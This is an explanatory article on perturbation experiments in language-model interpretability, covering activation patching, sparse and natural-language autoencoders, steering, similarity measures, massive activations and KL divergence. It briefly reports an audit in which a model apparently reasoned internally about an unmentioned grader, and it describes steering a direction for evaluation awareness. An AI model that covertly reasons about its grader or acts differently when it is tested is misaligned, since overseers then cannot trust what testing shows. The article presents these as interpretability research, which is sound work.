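# Measuring how much a language model's output changes when an intermediate representation is perturbed

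## What is perturbed, and where the change can be measured

A language model turns text into a prediction through a series of steps. Each step produces vectors, which are lists of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes them to the next step. In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one of these vectors while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, do this to check whether a simplified copy of a vector can replace the original, to find which parts of a model a behaviour depends on, and to push a model towards some behaviour without changing its other behaviour.

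Researchers have used some of these tools to audit commercial models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that researchers examined Claude Opus 4.8 during its training with a method that translates internal vectors into English. They found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. The reliability of such a translation depends partly on whether a vector rebuilt from the English would have the same effect inside the model.

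### From a token to a prediction

Most of the models in this literature are decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a learned table gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. For each token position, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, written x.

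Each layer l adds two terms to the stream, an attention output a and a feed-forward output f:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, each head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It takes the stream's vector at that position after attention has added its output, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

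After the last layer the model normalizes the residual vector. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction. A final matrix W, the unembedding, converts the normalized vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues leave the final normalization out of their formula for the logits, while *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it:

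P = softmax(W · norm(x))

The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives the next-token distribution P. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because P depends only on the differences between logits. To generate text, the model samples a token from P, appends it to the input and repeats the procedure.

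This architecture limits what a change can affect. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that feed-forward networks work on one position at a time and attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones. A change at layer 10 and position 50 therefore cannot affect positions 1 to 49 or any layer before the tenth. It affects position 50 in every later layer, and attention can spread it to later positions. A change after the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, because no attention layer remains to spread it.

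### Replacing x by x′

A perturbation replaces x by x′ at a stated layer and position and lets the rest of the forward pass run as usual, so that everything downstream follows from the new value. The same model on the same input without the change is the original run, with next-token distribution P; the perturbed run has next-token distribution Q. In a lightly adapted version of Ferrando and colleagues' notation, the effect is

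diff( f(input), f(input | do(x = x′)) )

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced and diff is whatever measure of difference the experimenter picks. Sometimes the target is the output of a single attention head or feed-forward network and not the whole residual vector. Since the stream is a sum, replacing a component's output o by o′ shifts the stream by exactly o′ − o at that point, and the same measures apply.

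Adding noise is the simplest kind of perturbation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by setting x′ = x + αd, where d is a unit vector and α is the distance moved. They applied this at every token position at once and increased α from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations are 81.59 apart on average. In the simplest version, d is drawn uniformly at random from all directions.

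Removal replaces an activation with a value meant to be uninformative. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros; mean ablation uses the average activation over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Removing an attention head that contributes to this answer shows how much the answer depends on that head, although a backup head can partly compensate for the removal.

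A more selective form of removal replaces an activation with one from another prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves an activation. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of its own. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation held information about the landmark. Everything the two prompts share stays constant, so the choice of prompts determines which information the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate information about the prompt's language, because the landmark is unchanged.

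The third kind of perturbation replaces x with a reconstruction, which is an approximate copy made by converting x into a more readable form and back. Papers on this topic repeatedly use two methods to make such copies.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions. For each activation, it computes a weight for every direction, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the activation as the weighted sum of the directions. Researchers label the directions afterwards, usually by looking at the text where each direction's weight is largest.

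A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with "ordinary English" (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train the two jointly to minimize the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

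An SAE reconstruction x′ can be put into the model in place of x. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this in nine models and recorded the rise in loss. Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 0.089 nats (units of the natural logarithm) from 2.725, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 8.5 per cent.

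Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length one before training an NLA, so its reconstructor recovers an activation's direction but not its length. An experimenter has to restore the length by setting x′ = ‖x‖ · x̂/‖x̂‖, where x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstructor's output, and the double bars denote length.

Steering, finally, adds a direction chosen to change what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". They took the NLA's description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction Δ. The steered activation was

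x′ = x + α‖x‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

so that α gives the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length. From α = 0.5 upwards "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A more usual source of directions is the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts. In the same work, a prompt that told the model it was under test, set against a matched control prompt, gave a direction for awareness of being evaluated.

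Steering and adding noise are algebraically the same operation, since both add a vector to the intermediate representation. They differ in how the experimenter chooses the vector's direction, so a random vector of equal length is a natural comparison for a steering result.

### Four places to look for the change

The change can be measured at the altered site itself by comparing x with x′, for instance by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) or by variance explained (the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions reproduce). This requires no further computation by the model. It is informative for reconstructions, because their error isn't known in advance. But for noise and steering, the experimenter chooses the distance between x and x′ (α in the noise formula above, α‖x‖ in the steering formula), and for zero ablation the distance is the length of x.

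One can also compare the original and perturbed residual streams at a later layer. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 and measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations at layer 11. When the question concerns a particular mechanism, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing a single internal quantity instead of the whole vector, such as one head's attention to one word or the strength of one SAE direction.

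The change can be measured at the end of the forward pass by comparing the model's next-token distributions without the perturbation (P) and with it (Q). KL divergence, the expected log ratio of P to Q under P, compares them over the entire vocabulary. Other measures use only a few tokens, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The loss on the true next token uses only one probability at each position.

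The last place to measure the change is the generated text. The couplet experiment worked less well than the disappearance of "rabbit" suggests. Steering succeeded in only about half the samples, and some of the altered lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Comparing vectors would not have revealed the odd wording, and anyone counting the word "mouse" would have scored that line as a success. But text also takes the most work to measure. It requires a forward pass for each new token, many samples because sampling is random, and a person or another model to judge the results.

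### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

The experimenter must also choose what text the two runs read, a choice that falls between the third place and the fourth. Under teacher forcing, both runs process the same fixed text, so any difference between P and Q comes from the perturbation. Each run continues with the next token of that text, regardless of what either run predicts, so one forward pass per run is enough to compare P with Q at every position. Lee and Heimersheim used this method on 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about two million tokens in all, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

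In free-running generation, each run continues from the tokens it has already produced. In the couplet example, one original completion was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and one steered completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". After "starving" and "ferocious", the two runs have different inputs, so their next-token distributions at the final word differ because of both the altered activation and the altered adjective. A KL divergence between those distributions would mix the two effects. Even two unperturbed runs end up with different inputs if each samples at random.

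Teacher forcing on the original line avoids the mixture, but it gives the probability that the steered model would assign to "rabbit" after "a starving", a phrase the steered model might seldom write. It also prevents small errors from building up as they would over a paragraph of the model's own text, since both runs continue from the same fixed text at every token. A free-running test includes this build-up and is closer to what a user of the altered model would see.

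The experimenter must also decide across how many tokens and layers to apply the perturbation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the couplet only at the line break, though every later token could still attend to the altered position. To steer towards evaluation awareness, they added vectors at every layer. These two interventions can have the same nominal strength but very different total effects.

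### Matching the measure to the purpose

No single measure suits all three uses of perturbation experiments. For checking a reconstruction, similarity at the altered site takes little compute and measures the error in the vector exactly, but it doesn't distinguish errors in directions that affect the model's output from errors in directions that don't. Substituting the reconstruction and measuring the loss or the KL divergence tests whether the error affects the prediction. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity (measured by squared error or loss) as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, because small gains on it do not reliably improve results on interpretability tasks.

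Someone looking for the components behind a behaviour wants a measure that responds to that behaviour and little else. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures. When the measures disagree, they most trust the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and they reserve KL divergence for questions about the output as a whole. The choice of measure can change the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, on prompts that ask for a fact about a subject. The subject's last token looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

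Steering is meant to change the model's output, so a KL divergence of zero on the target prompt would mean that it had failed. The quantity to bound is the change in everything else, namely the model's predictions on unrelated text and the coherence of what it writes. Bazzani and Mossing chose layer 12 of Qwen3-8B for their steering experiments because it gave the most coherent and effective results of the layers they tried. Coherence checks can be very limited, however. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number while its system prompt rewarded even ones, and the team steered the model's representation of "reward" towards "penalty". Odd answers became more frequent, more so than with a random vector, and the share of answers that were not numbers stayed at 0 per cent. This result rules out a gross breakdown on a prompt that calls for a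 single number, but it does not show how the same vector would affect a page of prose.

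## Comparing activations: cosine similarity, distance and variance explained

The usual scores for comparing x with x′ differ mainly in what they divide the error by, and this choice can change the conclusion. In one case below, reconstructions explain 99.96 per cent of the activations' variance by the standard calculation, but only 67 per cent when the calculation leaves out one direction.

### Distance, normalized error and cosine

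Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, where i runs over their entries:

‖x − x′‖ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

The distance between the original and perturbed activations gives the size of the displacement but not its direction. It is measured in the activations' own units, whose scale varies between models and layers. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where two real activations are about 82 apart on average, a distance of 10 is a small step. In a model whose activations have length 5, the same distance would be twice the length of an activation.

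Dividing the squared distance by the squared length of the original removes the units:

normalized squared error = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use this quantity as a training loss for an SAE that serves four language models at once.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) by both lengths:

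cos(x, x′) = x · x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the similarity.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the three measures relate:

‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ cos(x, x′)

If the two vectors have the same length, this simplifies to

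‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖ = √( 2(1 − cos(x, x′)) )

A cosine close to 1 therefore makes a displacement look smaller than it is. At a cosine of 0.99, the displacement is 14 per cent of the activation's length. At 0.95 it is 32 per cent, and at 0.5 it is as long as the activation. The cosine has to reach 0.99995 before the displacement falls to 1 per cent.

Researchers use this relation to train natural language autoencoders. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) rescale every vector to length √d, where d is the number of entries, so the mean squared error per entry equals 2(1 − cos). The training reward is the negative of that error, so it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular one and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

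Distance and cosine similarity can rank two reconstructions differently when the reconstructions have different lengths. If a reconstruction is r times as long as the original, its normalized squared error is 1 + r² − 2r·cos, which is smallest at r = cos. At a cosine of 0.5, a reconstruction as long as the original has an error of 1, while one half as long has an error of 0.75. Training on squared error therefore favours reconstructions that are too short, and cosine similarity does not reveal this because it does not depend on length.

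Ognev and colleagues show how much length can matter. SPARC, an earlier method for sharing one dictionary between models, discards the lengths of the activations. When they rescaled each of its reconstructions using the true length, SPARC explained 73 per cent of the variance on average across the four models. When they instead used one fixed scaling factor per model, which does not require knowing the true length, the figure fell to 64 per cent, even though the directions were the same.

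### Variance explained and the role of the mean

The fraction of variance unexplained compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean μ:

FVU = E‖x − x′‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Here E is an average over all tokens in a dataset, and variance explained is 1 − FVU. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a method that returns μ for every token, and it can exceed 1 for a worse method. Because FVU averages the errors before dividing, a token far from the mean can contribute far more to it than a typical token. Averaging per-token normalized errors instead gives each token's relative error the same weight.

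Normalized squared error and cosine are uncentred, meaning that they measure from zero instead of from μ. The difference between centred and uncentred scores depends on how large the mean is, because the average squared length has two parts:

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖²

Suppose the mean activation μ has length 3, and each activation differs from μ by a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to μ. Each activation then has a squared length of 10, 9 of which comes from the mean. A method that always returns μ has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each activation and a normalized squared error of only 0.1, even though it gives no information about the token and explains none of the variance. Two activations whose differences from μ are perpendicular to each other have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which falls to 0 after μ is subtracted from both. Using one to reconstruct the other would give a squared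 error of twice the variance.

The mean activation can reflect regularities that have little to do with what a researcher wants to compare. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measure how similar a model's activations are at two positions in a text. They first centre the activations and scale them to an average squared length of 1. In their derivation for single tokens, centring subtracts the matches that token frequencies alone would produce, such as two positions in an English text both holding "the" because the word is common. At the embedding layer, centring also removes the vector that encodes the position.

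A centred score depends on the dataset used to compute the mean and variance. To compare reconstructions of activations from an original model and from fine-tuned versions of it, Blasi Núñez and colleagues computed the mean and variance once, from the original model on neutral prompts, and used them for every version. With a separate variance for each version, a score could have changed because the activations had spread out, even if the errors had stayed the same.

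The team also used this variance as a unit for measuring how far fine-tuning moves an activation. They rescaled the original and fine-tuned activations to equal length, then divided the squared distance between them by the variance to get the "activation shift". The same ratio would work for any perturbation. A value of 1 means that the activation moved as far as a typical activation lies from the mean. Two activations drawn independently from the neutral prompts would give a value of 2 on average, because both differ from the mean.

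### When a few coordinates decide the score

Centring does not solve every problem with these measures. Take the vectors

x = (100, 1, 0) and x′ = (100, 0, 1)

Their dot product is 10,000 and each has a squared length of 10,001, so their cosine is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The normalized squared error is 0.0002, even though both of the smaller coordinates of x′ are wrong.

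If the first coordinate is 100 for every token, subtracting the mean removes it. Suppose instead that it is 100 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If all the other coordinates together have a variance of 1, a method that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and returns the mean for the others explains 99 per cent of the variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this problem in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations have 768 coordinates. They wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate, xᵢx′ᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had a mean of 180, while the others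 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine without much affecting which pairs were most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether the dominant coordinates drove the differences between pairs. They removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained 5 per cent of the variation after they removed one coordinate. In GPT-2's final layer, the new cosines explained 82 per cent after they removed one and 23 per cent after they removed three. Removing a few coordinates usually made little difference in the early layers.

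Their remedy was to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between the standardized vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. But standardization gives every coordinate the same variance, whether or not the model uses it, so it may still be the wrong scale for predicting the effect of a perturbation.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported that pre-trained transformer encoders such as BERT were "surprisingly fragile" to the removal of a very small number of features from the layer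 outputs. Large coordinates can thus be essential in some models or layers and nearly irrelevant in others, so it isn't safe to simply delete them from x and x′.

### Massive activations

In many recent models, the extreme values occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector. It loosely defines these as entries with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times that of the median entry. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. On a short input, at most four of about 40,000 entries were massive.

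These entries are always in the same few coordinates of a given model, but the tokens that have them vary between models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has them, and in Mixtral-8x7B, some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", have them as well. The entries appear abruptly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the model and shrink in the last few layers.

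Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to one entry in the input of a particular feed-forward network. The network's output contains massive activations when that entry is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

Sun and colleagues tested what these values do by altering them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, infinite and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero had no such effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

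The values therefore work like constants that the model depends on, and later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them. A reconstruction has to reproduce these values, which is easy because they hardly vary from one text to the next. But the difference between these few tokens and all the others can be nearly all of the variance, so reproducing that difference can be enough to give a method a low FVU.

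Massive activations can also cause numerical overflow. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-3 they exceeded the range of float16, a 16-bit format with a maximum of about 65,500, and produced infinite values. Computing a norm or distance involves squaring, so a single entry of 256 is enough to exceed that limit. These calculations therefore need a format with a wider range, such as 32-bit floating point.

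### Splitting the error along the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this effect inflates SAE scores. They trained SAEs on ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. Unless they state otherwise, the activations came from the middle layer, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE's dictionary had four times as many directions as the activation had coordinates, and the SAE could use at most 64 of them per token. They trained each SAE for 20,000 steps to minimize squared error.

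They split the error along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the centred activations vary most. Let w₁ be the share of the variance along PC1. The part of the error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so the two squared lengths add up, and

FVU = w₁ · FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(outside PC1)

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly. Error along it made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total, so the first term nearly vanishes:

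FVU(outside PC1) ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

The ordinary score understates the error in everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call the content, by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁). In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888 per cent of the variance, so the factor is about 890. The ordinary FVU was 0.00037, meaning the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but they left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

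The table gives results for seven of the models. "Bypass" is the remedy Delisle and Tan propose. The loss columns show the increase in next-token loss, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | FVU, all directions | FVU outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1, bypass | Rise in loss | Rise in loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
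| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The Qwen SAEs have the lowest ordinary FVU of the seven, and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest, 180 times as large. When PC1 is excluded, the Qwen SAEs' error is about one and a half times that of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs. Differences in variance explained between models can therefore reflect the models' massive activations more than the quality of the SAEs.

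PC1 does affect the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, while doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 with the overall average but stayed at 2.60 with a separate average for each token position. PC1 in that model mostly distinguishes the first position from the others. In Qwen, the position averages still raised the loss to 4.44.

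### The remedy and its effect on the loss

In the bypass method, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each centred activation, train the SAE on the remainder and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. This preserves a signal the language model depends on without requiring the SAE to reconstruct it. Error outside PC1 fell by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models they tested. The rise in loss shrank by 44 per cent in Qwen and by at most 11 per cent in the others. These loss figures come from one SAE per model and about 18,000 predictions each, so the small differences are less reliable than the large one.

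Bypass probably improves results by freeing capacity that the SAE would otherwise use on PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 directions on PC1. Bypass receives one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. But with the SAE limited to 63 directions to compensate, Qwen kept 99 per cent of its improvement in content error, and three other models kept between 68 and 80 per cent.

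The standard SAEs also distort removal experiments. An SAE can reproduce the PC1 component with a single dictionary direction along PC1, or with several directions that only partly align with it and whose other parts cancel out. Training runs with different random starting points learn different combinations. In five of the models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 directions whose removal raised the loss most. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of these had no close match in another run, whereas 50 directions chosen at random would leave 19 to 27 unmatched.

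Removing one direction from such a combination leaves the unwanted parts of the others uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of each direction outside PC1 reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. Much of the apparent importance of these directions therefore came from how the SAE had assembled PC1. In the affected models, the share of top-50 directions that recurred in another run rose from 4 to 39.5 per cent without bypass to 73 to 99.5 per cent with it.

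Another experiment in the same work shows that a reconstruction can have a larger total error but affect the model less. The researchers trained SAEs for Qwen on whitened activations, rescaled so that the dominant directions no longer had outsized variance. After they undid the rescaling, total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAEs, but error outside PC1 was 39 per cent lower. The loss with the reconstructions in place was 2.465 nats, compared with 2.505 for the standard SAEs.

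### Where the distortion is small

Not every model or dataset has this problem. In Gemma-2-9B, the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is only 3.3. The factor also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93 per cent of the variance in the middle of the model but 11 per cent in the last layer, where ordinary FVU understates the content error by only about an eighth.

Leaving out the first token of each passage removes the problem in some models. It cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share only falls from 96 to 92 per cent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7 per cent, because later tokens also have extreme values. Even in Llama, PC1's share is still 91 per cent with the first token left out if the text lacks the special marker that the tokenizer normally places before it.

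Passage length matters for a similar reason. Delisle and Tan found that a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6 per cent of the variance on 128-token passages but 88.1 per cent on 2,049-token passages, in which first tokens are much rarer. The explained variance fell even though the error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

Many released SAEs look much better in this respect than the ones Delisle and Tan trained. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the median ratio of content error to total error was between 1.02 and 1.05. Preprocessing explains part of this. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs centre and normalize each token's activation before encoding it. For one dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 when the researchers scored the normalized vectors and 10.9 when they scored the original ones.

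The Qwen Scope SAEs had a median ratio of 99 across all tokens. Their developers had trained them without activations of extreme length. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such activations, about 0.8 per cent of the total in the early and middle layers, the ratio in those layers fell to about 1.03. That is a fair score for ordinary tokens, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing every activation with its reconstruction. In a separate test, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 without the extreme activations and then used them on all tokens. The loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

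### Choosing a measure

For noise and steering, the experimenter already knows the distance between x and x′ but needs to express it in a unit that readers can interpret. Dividing by the length of x works if no coordinate dominates that length. Otherwise, a better unit is the typical distance between two real activations, computed over ordinary tokens, because 10 per cent of a massive activation's length could exceed the whole length of the activation at a neighbouring token.

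A report on a reconstruction should give a centred score and state the dataset, the passage length and the tokens used to compute the mean and variance. It should first check w₁, PC1's share of the variance, on those same tokens. If 1/(1 − w₁) is close to 1, ordinary FVU is adequate. If it is 10 or 900, the report should give the error outside PC1 alongside the total. It should also give the error along PC1 separately, since even a small error there can be harmful if the model depends on that direction. If several directions dominate the variance, the error can be split in the same way, with all of them in place of PC1.

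Tokens with massive activations are best scored separately. In Qwen-2.5-7B they made up 1.9 per cent of the tokens, but the standard SAE's squared error outside PC1 was on average 18 times as large on them as on the rest. Averaging over all tokens hides the error on each group. If a method is not meant to handle these tokens, the substitution test should leave their original activations in place, and the results should include the number of such tokens.

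Cosine similarity suits methods that recover only a direction, such as natural language autoencoders. Experimenters should also report the ratio ‖x′‖/‖x‖ and how they set the length of x′, because copying the length from the original activation gives the reconstruction information that it did not contain. A centred cosine, or the cosine between x and unrelated activations, shows how much of a high score comes from the mean. If unrelated activations score 0.9, a reconstruction that scores 0.95 is only halfway between that baseline and a perfect score of 1.

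## Comparing next-token distributions: KL divergence and its alternatives

Two reconstructions with the same activation error can change the model's predictions by very different amounts. To measure this change, researchers compare P and Q at each position under teacher forcing. A vocabulary can hold more than 200,000 tokens, most of which have almost no chance of coming next. The measures below all reduce the comparison to one number, but they differ in how much each token contributes to it.

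### KL divergence as extra surprise

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra surprise when the tokens come from P but the forecast is Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

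KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)
= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085 nats

Tokens drawn from P have an average surprise of 0.802 nats under P and 0.887 nats under Q, and the difference is the KL divergence. A token's term in the sum is negative if Q gives the token more probability than P does. The sum itself is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are equal.

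KL can also be written in terms of the change Δ that the perturbation makes to the logits. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), a study of rounding errors in a small GPT-2, gives the exact formula:

KL(P‖Q) = ln( Σᵢ P(i) · exp(Δᵢ) ) − Σᵢ P(i) · Δᵢ

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the next-token distribution unchanged, so the KL is zero. The distance between the two logit vectors would not be zero, which makes it a poor substitute. For small changes, KL is approximately half the variance of the logit change Δ, with each token weighted by its probability under P. KL therefore grows with the square of the logit change, so the logit changes behind a KL of 0.0001 nats are about a tenth as large as those behind a KL of 0.01.

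### The order of the arguments

Swapping the two distributions in the example gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.092 nats. Both orders have the same approximation for small logit changes, so their values differ substantially only when the distributions are far apart.

Suppose a perturbation changes the next-token distribution from P = (0.6, 0.4) to Q = (0.999, 0.001), almost eliminating the second token. KL(P‖Q) is 2.09 nats, because 40 per cent of tokens drawn from P are the second token, whose surprisal under Q is 6.9 nats. KL(Q‖P) is only 0.50 nats, because it averages over tokens drawn from Q, and those are almost never the second token. If the perturbation instead changes P = (0.999, 0.001) to Q = (0.6, 0.4), KL(P‖Q) is 0.50 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 2.09 nats.

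KL(P‖Q) is large when the perturbed model gives very low probability to tokens the original model is likely to produce, and KL(Q‖P) is large in the reverse case. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, describe the same asymmetry in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's distributions. Forward KL, with the teacher first, is "mode-covering" because the student must give some probability to everything the teacher might produce. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because the student can drop some of the teacher's options but must avoid tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher.

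Forward KL can stay small even if the perturbed model occasionally produces nonsense. Suppose the perturbation moves a share m of the probability onto tokens that previously had almost none and scales down all the others equally. KL(P‖Q) is then about −ln(1 − m), which is 0.01 nats for m = 1 per cent, however unlikely the new tokens were before. KL(Q‖P) is larger the less likely they were. For the same m, it is 0.08 nats if their combined probability was one in a million and 0.15 nats if it was one in a billion.

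KL(P‖Q) is the natural default for checking a reconstruction, because it averages over the original model's next-token distribution. For steering, KL(Q‖P) on unrelated prompts is also worth reporting, because users will read text sampled from the altered model.

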